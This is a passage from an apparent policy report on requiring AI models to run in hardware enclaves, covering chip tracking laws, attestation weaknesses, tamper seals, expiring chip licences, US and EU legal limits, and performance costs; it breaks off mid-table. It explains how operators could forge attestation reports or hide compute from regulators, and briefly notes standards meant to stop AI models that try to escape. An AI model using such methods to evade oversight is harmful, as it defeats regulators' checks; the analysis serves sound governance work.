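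The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him during technical discussions that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account. His account fits the technical evidence that rough location checks are cheap, but it comes from one supporter of the bill.

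The second measure is already in force. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau published an interim rule on remote access to AI chips, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) summarises. A company needs a licence to export or transfer covered chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles.

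Two features of the rule would be useful in an enclave law. It adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole, so an operator can't escape it by spreading one customer's work across several connected buildings. It also covers later changes in use, such as giving restricted customers access to chips that the operator bought for another purpose. To comply, operators have to find out who ultimately owns their customers and track how much computing power those customers can use. A regulator looking for undeclared AI would want the same records.

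The rule also extends licensing for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on, though it excludes some US-owned users. Licensing could produce more information about chips in those countries. The rule formally removes the export classification for AI model weights, which was part of an earlier regulation that the Trump administration had stopped enforcing.

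Both measures target chips and customers abroad. The duties in the March version of the Chip Security Act apply to exported chips, so Commerce could build a detailed record of GPUs in Malaysia but have none of those in Virginia. An enclave mandate would need a domestic register as well, since most of the largest clusters are in the United States.

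## Can the hardware be trusted when the regulated company owns it?

An attestation is good evidence about a company that controls only the software around a chip, but much weaker evidence about one that can physically open the server, as most companies regulated by a mandate could.

A bank that rents an enclave from a cloud company worries mostly about software attacks. It has less reason to fear physical tampering, because the cloud company guards its servers and would lose customers if tampering became known. Under a mandate, the company guarding the servers may also have a reason to tamper with them. It can work on a server in private, practise on spare machines and take as long as it likes.

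### Where the chip makers' promises stop

Memory encryption protects against a thief who removes the memory and tries to read it elsewhere (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, *Proof of Cloud*, 2025). But Intel and AMD exclude active tampering with a running machine from the attacks they aim to prevent.

Intel (2025) told customers that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when an attacker has physical access. It advised anyone who relies on an attestation to understand how the machine is physically protected. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published a day later, also excludes physical attacks from the protection offered by newer server processors. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD plans no fix for a recent physical attack because it considers such attacks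 out of scope. AMD has made at least one exception, since its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 for a flaw that also required physical access.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial threat models for AI accelerators also exclude physical attacks.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". That seems to overstate what the makers promised, since Intel had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. But a regulator would need enclaves that protect against physical access.

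### A forged report looks valid

In 2025 and 2026, researchers recovered attestation keys from commercial processors. A company with such a key can put the approved measurement and the regulator's fresh random number into a report and sign it. The certificates, signature and measurement will all pass the regulator's checks.

Requesting attestation reports more often doesn't help. Random requests catch cheating only if the server's chip produces accurate reports, and a forger can answer every request correctly. The regulator could withdraw its approval of a compromised chip, but a forged report wouldn't reveal that the chip was compromised.

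Firmware updates help a little. AMD's signing keys change with the firmware, so a regulator can make a stolen key useless by requiring a newer version. But a company that has extracted the chip's underlying secret can calculate the new key, and a company that still has the machine may be able to repeat the attack.

A register of machines limits the damage, because each stolen key is tied to one chip and a company would need a separate key for each server it wanted to misreport. Ansari argues that the most invasive physical attacks don't scale, since attacking thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive even for a state. This argument is less reassuring about small-scale cheating. In the earlier example of a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, the hidden 1% would fit in 13 eight-GPU servers, and the company would have to attack only those.

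An encrypted-weights rule is even more fragile, because a single forged report could give the company the key to the weights. The company would then have a readable copy that it could run anywhere. A regulator that wants the ability to stop a model therefore needs stronger hardware than a regulator that only wants to know which model is running.

### Who vouches for the machine?

An ordinary attestation identifies the chip but not the building it is in. Several schemes therefore add a second signature from someone who is supposed to know where the chip is.

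Rezabek and colleagues use the Trusted Platform Module, an older security chip that can report how a machine started. The cloud company certifies the modules in its own data centres. The verifier collects a report from the enclave and another from the module, and checks that their records of the start-up software match. This is meant to stop an operator from combining a module report from the cloud company's data centre with an enclave report from a machine kept somewhere else. The prototype ran on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's enclaves don't yet record enough about software loaded after launch for the same method to work.

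The scheme treats the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". Rezabek and colleagues reason that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That is plausible when a developer rents from an unrelated company, but it fails when Google runs Gemini in its own data centres. Cloud companies may also have a financial interest in the developers that rent from them. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic.

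*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme that needs no extra security chip. An organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor it manages and signs a certificate for it. A verifier checks the attestation as usual and then confirms that the identifier in it matches the certificate. A key stolen from another machine fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The organisation can also cancel a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. In tests on Intel machines, the scheme added about five milliseconds.

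Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. A regulated company that signed for its own servers would be such an attacker. The regulator or an independent inspector would have to sign instead, after seeing the processor in its server. Sakurai suggests that, when a machine goes into service, any identity data that could later help a forger should be cleared. An inspector could insist on watching this, but the certificate still couldn't show what happened after the inspector left.

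Chip makers have begun to offer their own versions. AMD gives registered cloud companies a signing key that identifies them. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations.

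| Scheme | Who vouches | Processors | Weakness under a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud key | AMD and a registered cloud company | AMD | The cloud company may be the one under scrutiny |
| Intel's ownership statement | The machine's owner | Intel | The owner vouches for itself |
| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The cloud company | Intel, in the prototype | The cloud company may be the one under scrutiny |
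| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and, in emulation, Arm | The signer may not control who can reach the machine |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Any whose identifier the members accept | Someone may tamper after registration |

Sakurai considers the Alliance's method costly because it can involve members witnessing a machine in person and attaching tamper-evident radio tags. Unlike the cheaper schemes, though, it gives a regulator a witness from outside the company. All these schemes identify the server's main processor, so a regulator would also need to link each GPU to its location.

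### Guarding the room and the chip

The most detailed plan for physical protection is the draft standard for SL5, or Security Level 5, a term from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. A non-profit task force, whose contributors include security staff from frontier developers, released version 0.1 in March 2026. The task force wants AI companies to be able to resist the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The imagined attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people, up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of anything public.

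Under the draft, sensitive machines would sit in closed rooms behind interlocking doors, with at least two specially vetted people present at all times. Models would run in "Weight Enclaves", which in this standard are isolated groups of machines in one building, not hardware enclaves. Hardware would cap how fast data could leave, and each organisation would choose its own cap. At 20 kilobytes a second, enough for the 5,000 tokens a second in the earlier example, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than a year and a half.

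Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators to control access to their own memory, whereas NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the processor's enclave for that. They want the chips to resist tampering wherever data are readable, including in the cores that do the calculations. Chip makers have to include these features before they finalise a design, so a buyer can't add them later. Buyers should also test a sample of the chips before accepting a delivery.

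The draft standard is aimed at spies, thieves and disloyal employees, and later versions are meant to deal more directly with AI models that try to escape. Its safeguards are weaker against a dishonest owner. The company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that the site complies. A two-person rule achieves little if both people work for the company that ordered the tampering, and a cap on network traffic doesn't stop an owner from carrying out a disk. A regulator could adapt the standard by certifying sites itself and requiring one of the two people to be an outsider. That might be tolerable at a handful of frontier data centres, but hardly at every company that runs a chatbot.

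A less ambitious approach is to accept that an owner can break into a machine and try to ensure that break-ins leave traces. An inspector could seal each server at registration and later check the seals on a random sample. The 10,000 accelerators in the example sit in 1,250 servers. If the company had tampered with 13 servers, a random sample of 250 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If tampering left a recognisable mark only half the time, the chance of detecting any would fall to about 75%.

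Repairs would complicate this, because technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts. To keep the company from passing off tampering as a repair, it would have to log every broken seal, and an inspector would have to attend some of the repairs or re-examine the machines afterwards.

Hardware that destroys its secrets when opened, like the casing Ammann and Dalrymple propose, would be stronger. According to Ansari, designers of such hardware concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and that reaching a high physical standard could take several years.

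### Why trust the chip maker?

Seals and second signatures don't help if the chip maker certifies a false identity. Gloria Z says the origin of the keys is the hardest part of enclave hardware to accept. Anyone who can certify a new key could in principle produce valid attestation reports without having a chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA have that power over their own products, and potentially so does anyone who can rob, bribe or legally compel them.

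An American regulator might accept this, since it can demand records from an American chip maker and sue the company. But the regulated companies would include the chip makers' largest customers, and Google, which would itself be regulated, designs its own hardened TPUs. The AMD processor in the new TPU 8tx servers could at least provide a signature from outside Google.

Other governments have more reason to refuse. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no back doors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence, but NVIDIA couldn't easily have proved its denial either, because a clean design doesn't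 prove that every chip matches it.

An enclave mandate could make that suspicion harder to dispel, because it might require the functions China was worried about, such as chips that report to an outside authority and models that stop when a foreign key holder withholds permission. Ansari contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of the states concerned and can't switch them off remotely. One proposal would require approval from all or most of a group of governments before certain AI computations could run, but nobody has built such a system. The US government would likewise be unlikely to accept an attestation that only Huawei guaranteed.

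Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on chip makers based in one country. Apple requires sensitive components to have roots of trust from at least two vendors, which is a useful precedent, though Intel and NVIDIA, which make the processors and GPUs in its Google-hosted system, are both American. A treaty might need each server to have a second security chip, from another country, that checks the same machine.

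Publishing the design of a chip's security-critical part would help with some of this. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the small block that holds a chip's identity and checks the first software it runs. Anyone can study them for mistakes or deliberate weaknesses. Gloria Z reports that some open designs have been used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. The designers of the tamper-proof "guarantee processor" described earlier recommend basing it on OpenTitan or Caliptra.

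But an open design covers only that block, not the rest of the processor or its memory encryption. Publishing the design also can't prove that the factory followed it. An auditor could watch the production line, but then other countries would have to trust the auditor. An open design also doesn't settle who certifies the keys. A chip could derive its identity from microscopic differences that arise during manufacture, so nobody would have to install a secret. But someone would still have to record which identities belonged to genuine chips, and that person could add a false one.

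### How strong is the opponent?

Whether these weaknesses are fatal depends on who is trying to cheat, and how hard.

**A firm cutting corners.** This company wants to save money or avoid a delay. It might skip a firmware update, switch off an unpopular filter or exploit a setting that the measurement doesn't cover, but it won't set up a laboratory to attack its own servers. Ansari judges that signed firmware, secure start-up and hardware identities can in principle deal with such a company. A mandate should work reasonably well against it, provided the measurements are complete and the regulator keeps its minimum firmware versions up to date. Today's hardware already makes it harder to cheat unnoticed than self-reporting would.

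**A determined firm** stands to gain enough to physically attack a few machines. University researchers have recovered attestation keys, so a well-funded company could presumably hire people able to do the same. Ansari's *Beyond Training* nevertheless rates enclave attestation as adequate against a medium-capability operator, assuming cloud companies turn it into a finished product. That rating looks optimistic, because Ansari's earlier review puts selective physical attacks within reach of well-resourced groups below the level of a state. The newer ratings are also odd in scoring attestation lower against a weak operator than against a medium one, since anything that stops the stronger firm should stop the weaker one too.

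Against such a firm, attestation would have to be one part of a wider system with registered chips, sealed servers and outside witnesses. An attack would still be possible, but the company would have to involve technicians who might talk and leave traces that an inspector might find. Ansari's test for opponents below the level of a state is whether cheating costs more than complying. That is a sensible test for a regulator, though a firm that could earn billions from a hidden model might still take the risk.

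In *Beyond Training*, Ansari assesses twenty mechanisms and finds none adequate against a capable state that runs its own AI systems. Ansari rates seventeen as inadequate and three as partial protection: enclave attestation, cryptographic signatures on an AI agent's actions, and limits on how much a customer can use a service. Attestation falls short because a state could compromise the chip maker's keys or the service that checks attestation reports.

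This finding matters less for a domestic law than it may seem, because the state would be the regulator. A foreign state might still try to steal an American company's weights, but it wouldn't normally own the servers, and the company would have good reason to help keep it out. The SL5 measures suit that case well. The finding is much more damaging to a treaty, because each government would have to believe reports from machines its rival controls.

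For that situation, Ansari argues that the standard should be tamper-evident hardware, on the IAEA's model, rather than tamper-proof hardware. A state that attacks its own chips would then risk leaving signs for inspectors to find. Inspectors might notice that a chip doesn't match the register, or cut open a sample and examine its layers.

This seems the right standard, but it depends on the state letting inspectors in and allowing them to destroy some of its chips. It is also weakest against what Ansari considers the more serious threat from states, a back door inserted during design or manufacture. Every chip from that production run would contain the same back door, so comparing the chips with each other would not reveal it. Inspectors would need to compare them with a trusted copy of the design, and no chip maker publishes one for most of the processor.

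## What could a regulator do about a breach, and would the courts allow it?

A regulator's options range from correction notices, fines and bans to chips that stop working when a licence expires. Notices, fines and bans need little more than a statute and staff, and the European Commission already has such powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. The chips would need years of development. In the United States, an enclave mandate would almost certainly need a clear order from Congress, and courts could still strike down some versions as unconstitutional.

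### From a correction notice to a dead chip

If the chatbot company with 2,000 servers missed a required firmware update, the regulator could issue a correction notice with a deadline, and new attestations would show whether the company had met it. The EU's procedure can also start with mild measures. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and then require its provider to fix a problem. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding.

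The regulator's next option is a fine, which the EU caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the cap for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 of the AI Act applies the 3% cap to those refusals too. An enclave law should also use the same cap for both, because otherwise a company could reduce its fine by withholding attestations that would expose a serious breach.

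Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a US bill in September 2026 with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). If an enclave law set the same penalty, the fine would depend on how the law counted violations. A year-long breach counted as one violation could bring a fine of up to about $91 million, while counting each of the 2,000 servers separately could bring fines of up to $500 million a day.

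Fines also deter less when breaches are hard to find. A company with a turnover of €40 billion risks a fine of at most €1.2 billion in the EU. If it has an even chance of escaping detection, the expected fine is at most €600 million, and a hidden model could be worth more than that.

A ban on deployment is harder to treat as a business expense. The Commission can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A regulator could also order a cloud company to cut off a customer. Ansari rates this measure as deployable today because cloud companies already suspend accounts. Neither a ban nor a cut-off physically stops a developer from using the model internally in its own data centre.

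A regulator could stop a model by refusing to release the decryption key for its weights, provided that the regulator controls the key and the company has no readable copy of the weights. Other work on the same servers could continue. Letting a chip's licence expire would stop everything the chip runs, so the regulator would need a stronger reason to do that.

| Sanction | Readiness | Main weakness |
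|---|---|---|
| Correction notice | Usable today | A dishonest company can ignore it or fake the repair |
| Fine | Usable today where a statute allows it | The breach may be worth more than the expected fine |
| Ban on deployment | Usable today in the EU | The company may still run the model internally |
| Refusal to release the key | Key services exist, but no regulator is known to use one this way | A readable copy defeats it |
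| Chip that stops without a licence | Needs development | It also stops lawful work |

### How an expiring licence works

Software companies have long sold licences that expire. For AI chips, the hardware itself would check the licence. Representative Bill Foster's talk and the review by O'Gara and colleagues together give the main steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent device number and stores the licence issuer's public key in memory that nobody can change.
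2. The owner applies for a licence, and the issuer checks that the owner has met the conditions, such as filing reports.
3. The issuer writes a licence containing the device number, a serial number and an expiry date, then signs it with its private key.
4. When the chip starts up, protected code checks the signature. It rejects a licence for another chip, or one with a lower serial number than the last licence it accepted.
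5. The code compares the expiry date with a trusted clock that the owner can't reset. Foster says NVIDIA's GPU modules already contain a suitable timer, so the chip doesn't have to be online.
6. With a valid licence, the chip starts normally. Without one, it refuses to start or runs very slowly. Ansari describes a RAND design that cuts performance to 1%.

Foster suggests renewing licences every six months. But if the chip checks its licence only at start-up, an owner can keep using it after the licence expires by never restarting the chip, so a law would also have to require checks during operation. Foster also points to an unresolved problem with the start-up check: NVIDIA's public documents refer to a debugging mode that appears to bypass it.

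Shorter licences let a regulator stop a chip's use sooner. If the regulator decides at a random moment to refuse renewal, the owner of a chip with a six-month licence can use it for another three months on average. With one-week licences, that falls to three and a half days, but 10,000 chips then need 520,000 licences a year instead of 20,000. A short licence also gives the issuer less time to recover from a breakdown before lawful services stop.

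Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the licence check across the chip. Thousands of small circuits would each control an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero, adds to it when it receives a valid licence, and subtracts one for every operation. At zero it blocks the operation, so an operator can't avoid the check by leaving the machine on. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

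Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, perhaps days, for operators to restore a broken connection. Using different signing keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a stolen key. A firmware version could arrive sooner because it would use security hardware that chips already have, but someone with physical access could defeat it more easily.

Licence locks already exist commercially. Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues mention, unlocks extra features on a processor after the customer pays. An AI licence would face far more determined attackers, and researchers haven't settled what the chip should count or how to issue licences to hundreds of thousands of chips. Ansari therefore classes both hardware licences and off-switches as still needing research and development.

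### Any four of six countries

A single issuer of licences would have enormous power over everyone else's computers. Foster proposes sharing that power among six countries that control key parts of the chip supply chain. Each would hold part of the signing key, and any four could issue a licence. An untrustworthy government couldn't authorise chips alone, and the system would still work if it lost one or two members. Foster gives the example of Taiwan, whose government might not survive a war.

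Accepting any four of the six signatures also makes breakdowns less likely to stop lawful work. If each country's office is independently unreachable 1% of the time, a licence that needs all six signatures is unavailable 5.9% of the time, while one that needs any four is unavailable about 0.002% of the time.

Foster describes splitting a key and reassembling it, but reassembly would briefly put the whole key in one place, where someone could copy it. A threshold signature avoids this by letting four holders produce a valid signature without combining their parts. A domestic version might require signatures from any two of the regulator, an independent auditor and a court-appointed official.

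Politics is a bigger obstacle. Under the four-of-six rule, any three members could block renewals and shut down chips in the other three countries, or in countries that hold no key. Ansari thinks remote disablement is technically possible after more research, but considers it politically speculative because many states would reject such outside control. Foster sees an advantage in having to agree on licence conditions, since this would give international AI safety meetings something concrete to negotiate.

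### When a whole generation of processors fails

All these sanctions are meant for a company that did something wrong. The case is harder if researchers find a way to forge attestations from a widely used generation of processors. A company using those processors has broken no rule, but the regulator can no longer tell honest reports from forged ones.

Suppose 1,200 of the chatbot's 2,000 servers use the flawed processor, and the service needs 1,600 servers at its busiest. If the regulator withdraws approval at once, 800 remain, enough for half of peak demand. If the company can replace 100 servers a week, it needs eight weeks to restore full service and 12 to replace all the flawed servers. A grace period would keep the chatbot running during the replacement, but reports from 60% of its servers would be little more reliable than the company's own assurances.

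The regulator could treat models differently, requiring the company to move its riskiest model to the 800 sound servers while letting the flawed servers run a less capable one. It could also refuse to release more keys to the flawed servers but let those already running continue until their keys expired. A flawed server that restarted to install a security patch would then lose access to its model, so the rule would need an exception for restarts that an outside inspector witnesses.

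Different flaws call for different responses. A workable rule could set them out in advance, with periods something like these:

| Flaw | New machines | Machines already running |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attack, patch available | Approve only with the patch | Install it within 7 days and attest again |
| Remote attack, no patch | No approval | Stop the riskiest models within 24 hours and the rest within 30 days |
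| Attack that needs physical access | Approve only with outside supervision | Continue for up to 90 days with seals and surprise inspections |
| Theft of the chip maker's master key | No approval | Treat every report as unverified and stop covered models that outside inspectors cannot check |

The law would also have to specify who declares a flaw. Chip makers shouldn't have the final say, because they have a commercial reason to play down defects. An independent technical panel could advise the regulator, which would have to decide within a few days. During the grace period, public records should mark the affected reports as unverified. Inspectors should recheck a sample of earlier reports, since someone may have used the flaw before researchers published it.

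Every grace period needs a fixed end, or companies will have little reason to replace expensive servers. Companies also need a way to prepare, such as using a variety of chip designs, which O'Gara and colleagues point out limits how many chips one attack can affect. If the chatbot company had split its servers evenly between two unrelated processors, it would have kept 1,000 servers instead of 800. A regulator could require essential services to keep reserve servers on a second design and exempt smaller services.

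Lawmakers have tended to leave this problem open. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act. The draft did not specify how to verify a chip's location if someone had compromised its enclave, but it did prohibit security features that could disable a chip without due process.

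### Could a US agency order the change itself?

The clearest warning for regulators is the "broadcast flag" rule for digital television. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered manufacturers to make digital receivers recognise the flag, a code in the broadcast signal meant to stop people from redistributing programmes. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2005 (*American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, FindLaw).

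The FCC had cited no specific statute giving it this power and relied on its general authority over broadcasting, which covers television sets while they receive a signal. The flag took effect only after the broadcast had finished, so the court held that the FCC had gone beyond what Congress allowed. Courthouse News describes another ruling that threw out FCC rules on television equipment for similar reasons.

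Neither ruling prevents Congress from requiring a particular product design. In 2012 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require electronic logging devices in most interstate trucks, and an appeals court upheld the resulting rule in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016, Justia). The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal (Holland & Knight, 2017).

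An agency that tried to require enclaves without a new law would have to argue that an existing broad power over security or commerce covers them, and that argument looks weak. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it ended judges' deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The March version of the Chip Security Act would not help much, because its duties apply to exported chips.

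Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it begins proceedings to revoke the licence, although it can act faster for wilful misconduct or danger to the public. If a company applies for renewal on time, a licence for a continuing activity generally stays valid until the agency decides. If a chip stopped working while the company's renewal application was pending, the agency could therefore be in breach of the Act. To avoid this, Congress could write an exception into the new law, or require the agency to issue temporary licences while it considers renewals.

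### Inspections without a warrant

Under the Fourth Amendment, inspectors usually need a warrant to enter a business's private premises without consent. Courts make an exception for "closely regulated" industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allows warrantless inspections in these industries only if the government has a substantial interest, inspecting without a warrant is necessary, and the law limits when and how inspectors search. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to extend the exception to hotels and said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

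Lower courts have both upheld and struck down compulsory electronic monitoring. The court that upheld the truck devices considered trucking heavily regulated, according to *CA7*, a case note on a Fourth Amendment blog. In 2023 another appeals court struck down a rule that made charter fishing boats transmit their location continuously. Justia's *Mexican Gulf v. U.S. Dept. of Comm* (2023) records that the rule had no basis in the statute and "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment". But the court decided the case on grounds other than the Fourth Amendment, as Mondaq's *national fisheries gps tracking rule for charter boats dead in the water* points out. The court also faulted the government for using the history of commercial fishing to justify inspections of charter boats.

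Supporters of an enclave mandate could argue that frontier AI poses unusual dangers, that only surprise checks work, and that a software hash reveals far less than a search of someone's files. AI companies could reply that the industry has no long history of federal inspection, and that a new statute can't immediately create one. They could add that continuous reports would also cover lawful research. In its *Thompson v Wilson Amicus Brief* (2026), the American Farm Bureau Federation raised a related question before the Supreme Court about whether close regulation of lobster fishing justifies tracking boats even when their owners use them for something else.

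No court is known to have decided whether frontier AI is a closely regulated industry, or whether compulsory attestation is a search. Congress could avoid relying on the warrant exception for closely regulated industries by providing quick administrative warrants for data-centre visits and letting companies challenge demands for records before they face a penalty. An inspector who signs up as an ordinary customer and requests an attestation probably needs no warrant, because the company offers the same access to the public.

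### Is a model's code speech?

Developers would have their strongest free-speech claim against a rule requiring encrypted weights, because it would stop them from publishing their models. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers likewise exchange and study weights, so a developer could argue that the First Amendment protects publishing them too.

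The government could answer that weights mainly make a machine work and that hardly anyone reads them to learn what their author thinks. It could cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another appeals court treated code as speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed. No court is known to have decided which argument applies to model weights.

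A genuine-enclave rule has the best chance of surviving a court challenge because it governs where a program runs, regardless of its output. An approved-software rule is legally riskier if officials must approve every system prompt, particularly if they can reject one because of the political views it encourages. Judges are deeply suspicious of laws that require official permission before someone speaks. Limiting approval to security code and a few defined safeguards would make the rule easier to defend.

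A developer might also object to writing code the state demands, such as an audit log. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone, and the dispute ended without a ruling on appeal.

### What can the EU already inspect?

The European Commission has a much clearer legal basis for demanding evidence from AI developers. Its AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

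When evaluating a model under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can request source code, weights, access to the hosting infrastructure, and the same access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, and it normally has five years from the breach to act.

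These powers would let the Commission examine attestations, but would not let it check any server at any moment. Each demand for model access needs a decision that specifies the method, conditions and time limit. The regulation allows real-time data sharing, so a decision could perhaps require a stream of attestations during an evaluation. Surprise visits to data centres would probably need a new legal power. The AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a recommendation to expand its supervisory staff for these models to at least 160 by 2030.

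The Commission might be able to require a single company to use enclaves under the existing Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to protect them adequately, and the Commission can order measures to reduce a serious risk. If a developer had repeatedly failed to secure its weights, the Commission could argue that enclaves were the necessary remedy. Requiring every provider to use enclaves would probably need new legislation, because the Act's code of practice is voluntary and allows other methods.

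Either measure would have to be proportionate. EU courts ask whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether a less restrictive one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive. Developers could argue that enclaves are unsuitable because an owner can tamper with them, and that inspections or ordinary security would achieve as much. The Commission could reply that an imperfect safeguard can still be useful, and that inspectors can't see what software is running on thousands of servers without hardware support.

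The Commission could most easily defend a duty that covered only the most dangerous models, allowed time to replace old chips, and made an exception for equally secure alternatives. EU courts usually give lawmakers considerable freedom in complex economic and technical matters. In 2010, for example, the Court of Justice upheld a cap on mobile roaming charges despite objections from large phone companies. A universal mandate would be much harder to justify, because it would impose the same burden on a hospital's small model as on a frontier system. No EU court is known to have ruled on either kind of enclave mandate.

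## What would it cost to run AI this way?

An AI service needs roughly 3% more chips to run in enclaves if its software is carefully tuned. With ordinary software it often needs 15% to 50% more, and in the worst cases nearly twice as many. A mandate would also require companies to replace unsuitable chips, adapt their software and pay for reviews. Large developers could afford most of these costs, but small operators might not be able to.

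### Why encrypted links slow the work

A GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed in confidential mode. The main operation in an AI model is multiplying large matrices. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell GPU, did this in confidential mode at 99.8% of its normal speed. Data inside the GPU are already decrypted, so it has nothing to decrypt while it calculates.

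The delays come from the links between chips. The main processor directs the GPU by sending it commands, and Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that sending one to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. The extra 12 microseconds add up. One model in their tests needed about 185 commands for each step, in which it produces one more token for every request it is handling:

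185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

The whole step took 4.5 milliseconds normally and 6.8 in confidential mode, so the commands account for almost all of the difference. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands on the GPU and replaying it with a single command. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, recording the whole sequence cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

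Another delay comes at the end of each step, when the GPU sends the new tokens back to the processor. Normally the processor prepares the next step during the copy. In confidential mode the program has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. When Asad and Grunseid ran a model with eight billion weights on standard software, confidential mode reduced the share of time the GPU was busy from 74% to 57%, and output fell by 39%. A separate part of the program can handle the copying so that the main part can continue. With this and other patches, a larger model on one GPU lost less than 1% of its output under most loads.

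Confidential computing also slows communication between GPUs, which matters for models that run on several GPUs because the GPUs exchange partial results many times for each token. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds per small exchange on Blackwell GPUs. The delay was almost the same on Hopper GPUs, which don't encrypt these links, so encryption can't be the main cause. They attribute the delay to NVIDIA's closed firmware, which outsiders can't easily improve. Blackwell's confidential mode also turns off a feature that lets the switch between the GPUs add up their results, so the GPUs must add them up themselves.

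Faster chips can lose a larger share of their output, because they finish their calculations sooner but wait just as long for the links. Yin and Wang ran the same workload on two Blackwell GPUs and lost about 10% of output on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300. Hardware that encrypts the links itself should eventually reduce the delay, but the machines in these tests didn't support it.

### What did the tests find?

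The 2026 results range from almost no loss to a loss of more than half. Besides the three studies above, the main ones are NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*; *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), a test on a rented Google Cloud server; and *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026), a university study. Several of them used vLLM or SGLang, two popular open-source programs for serving models.

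| Test | Hardware | Workload | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
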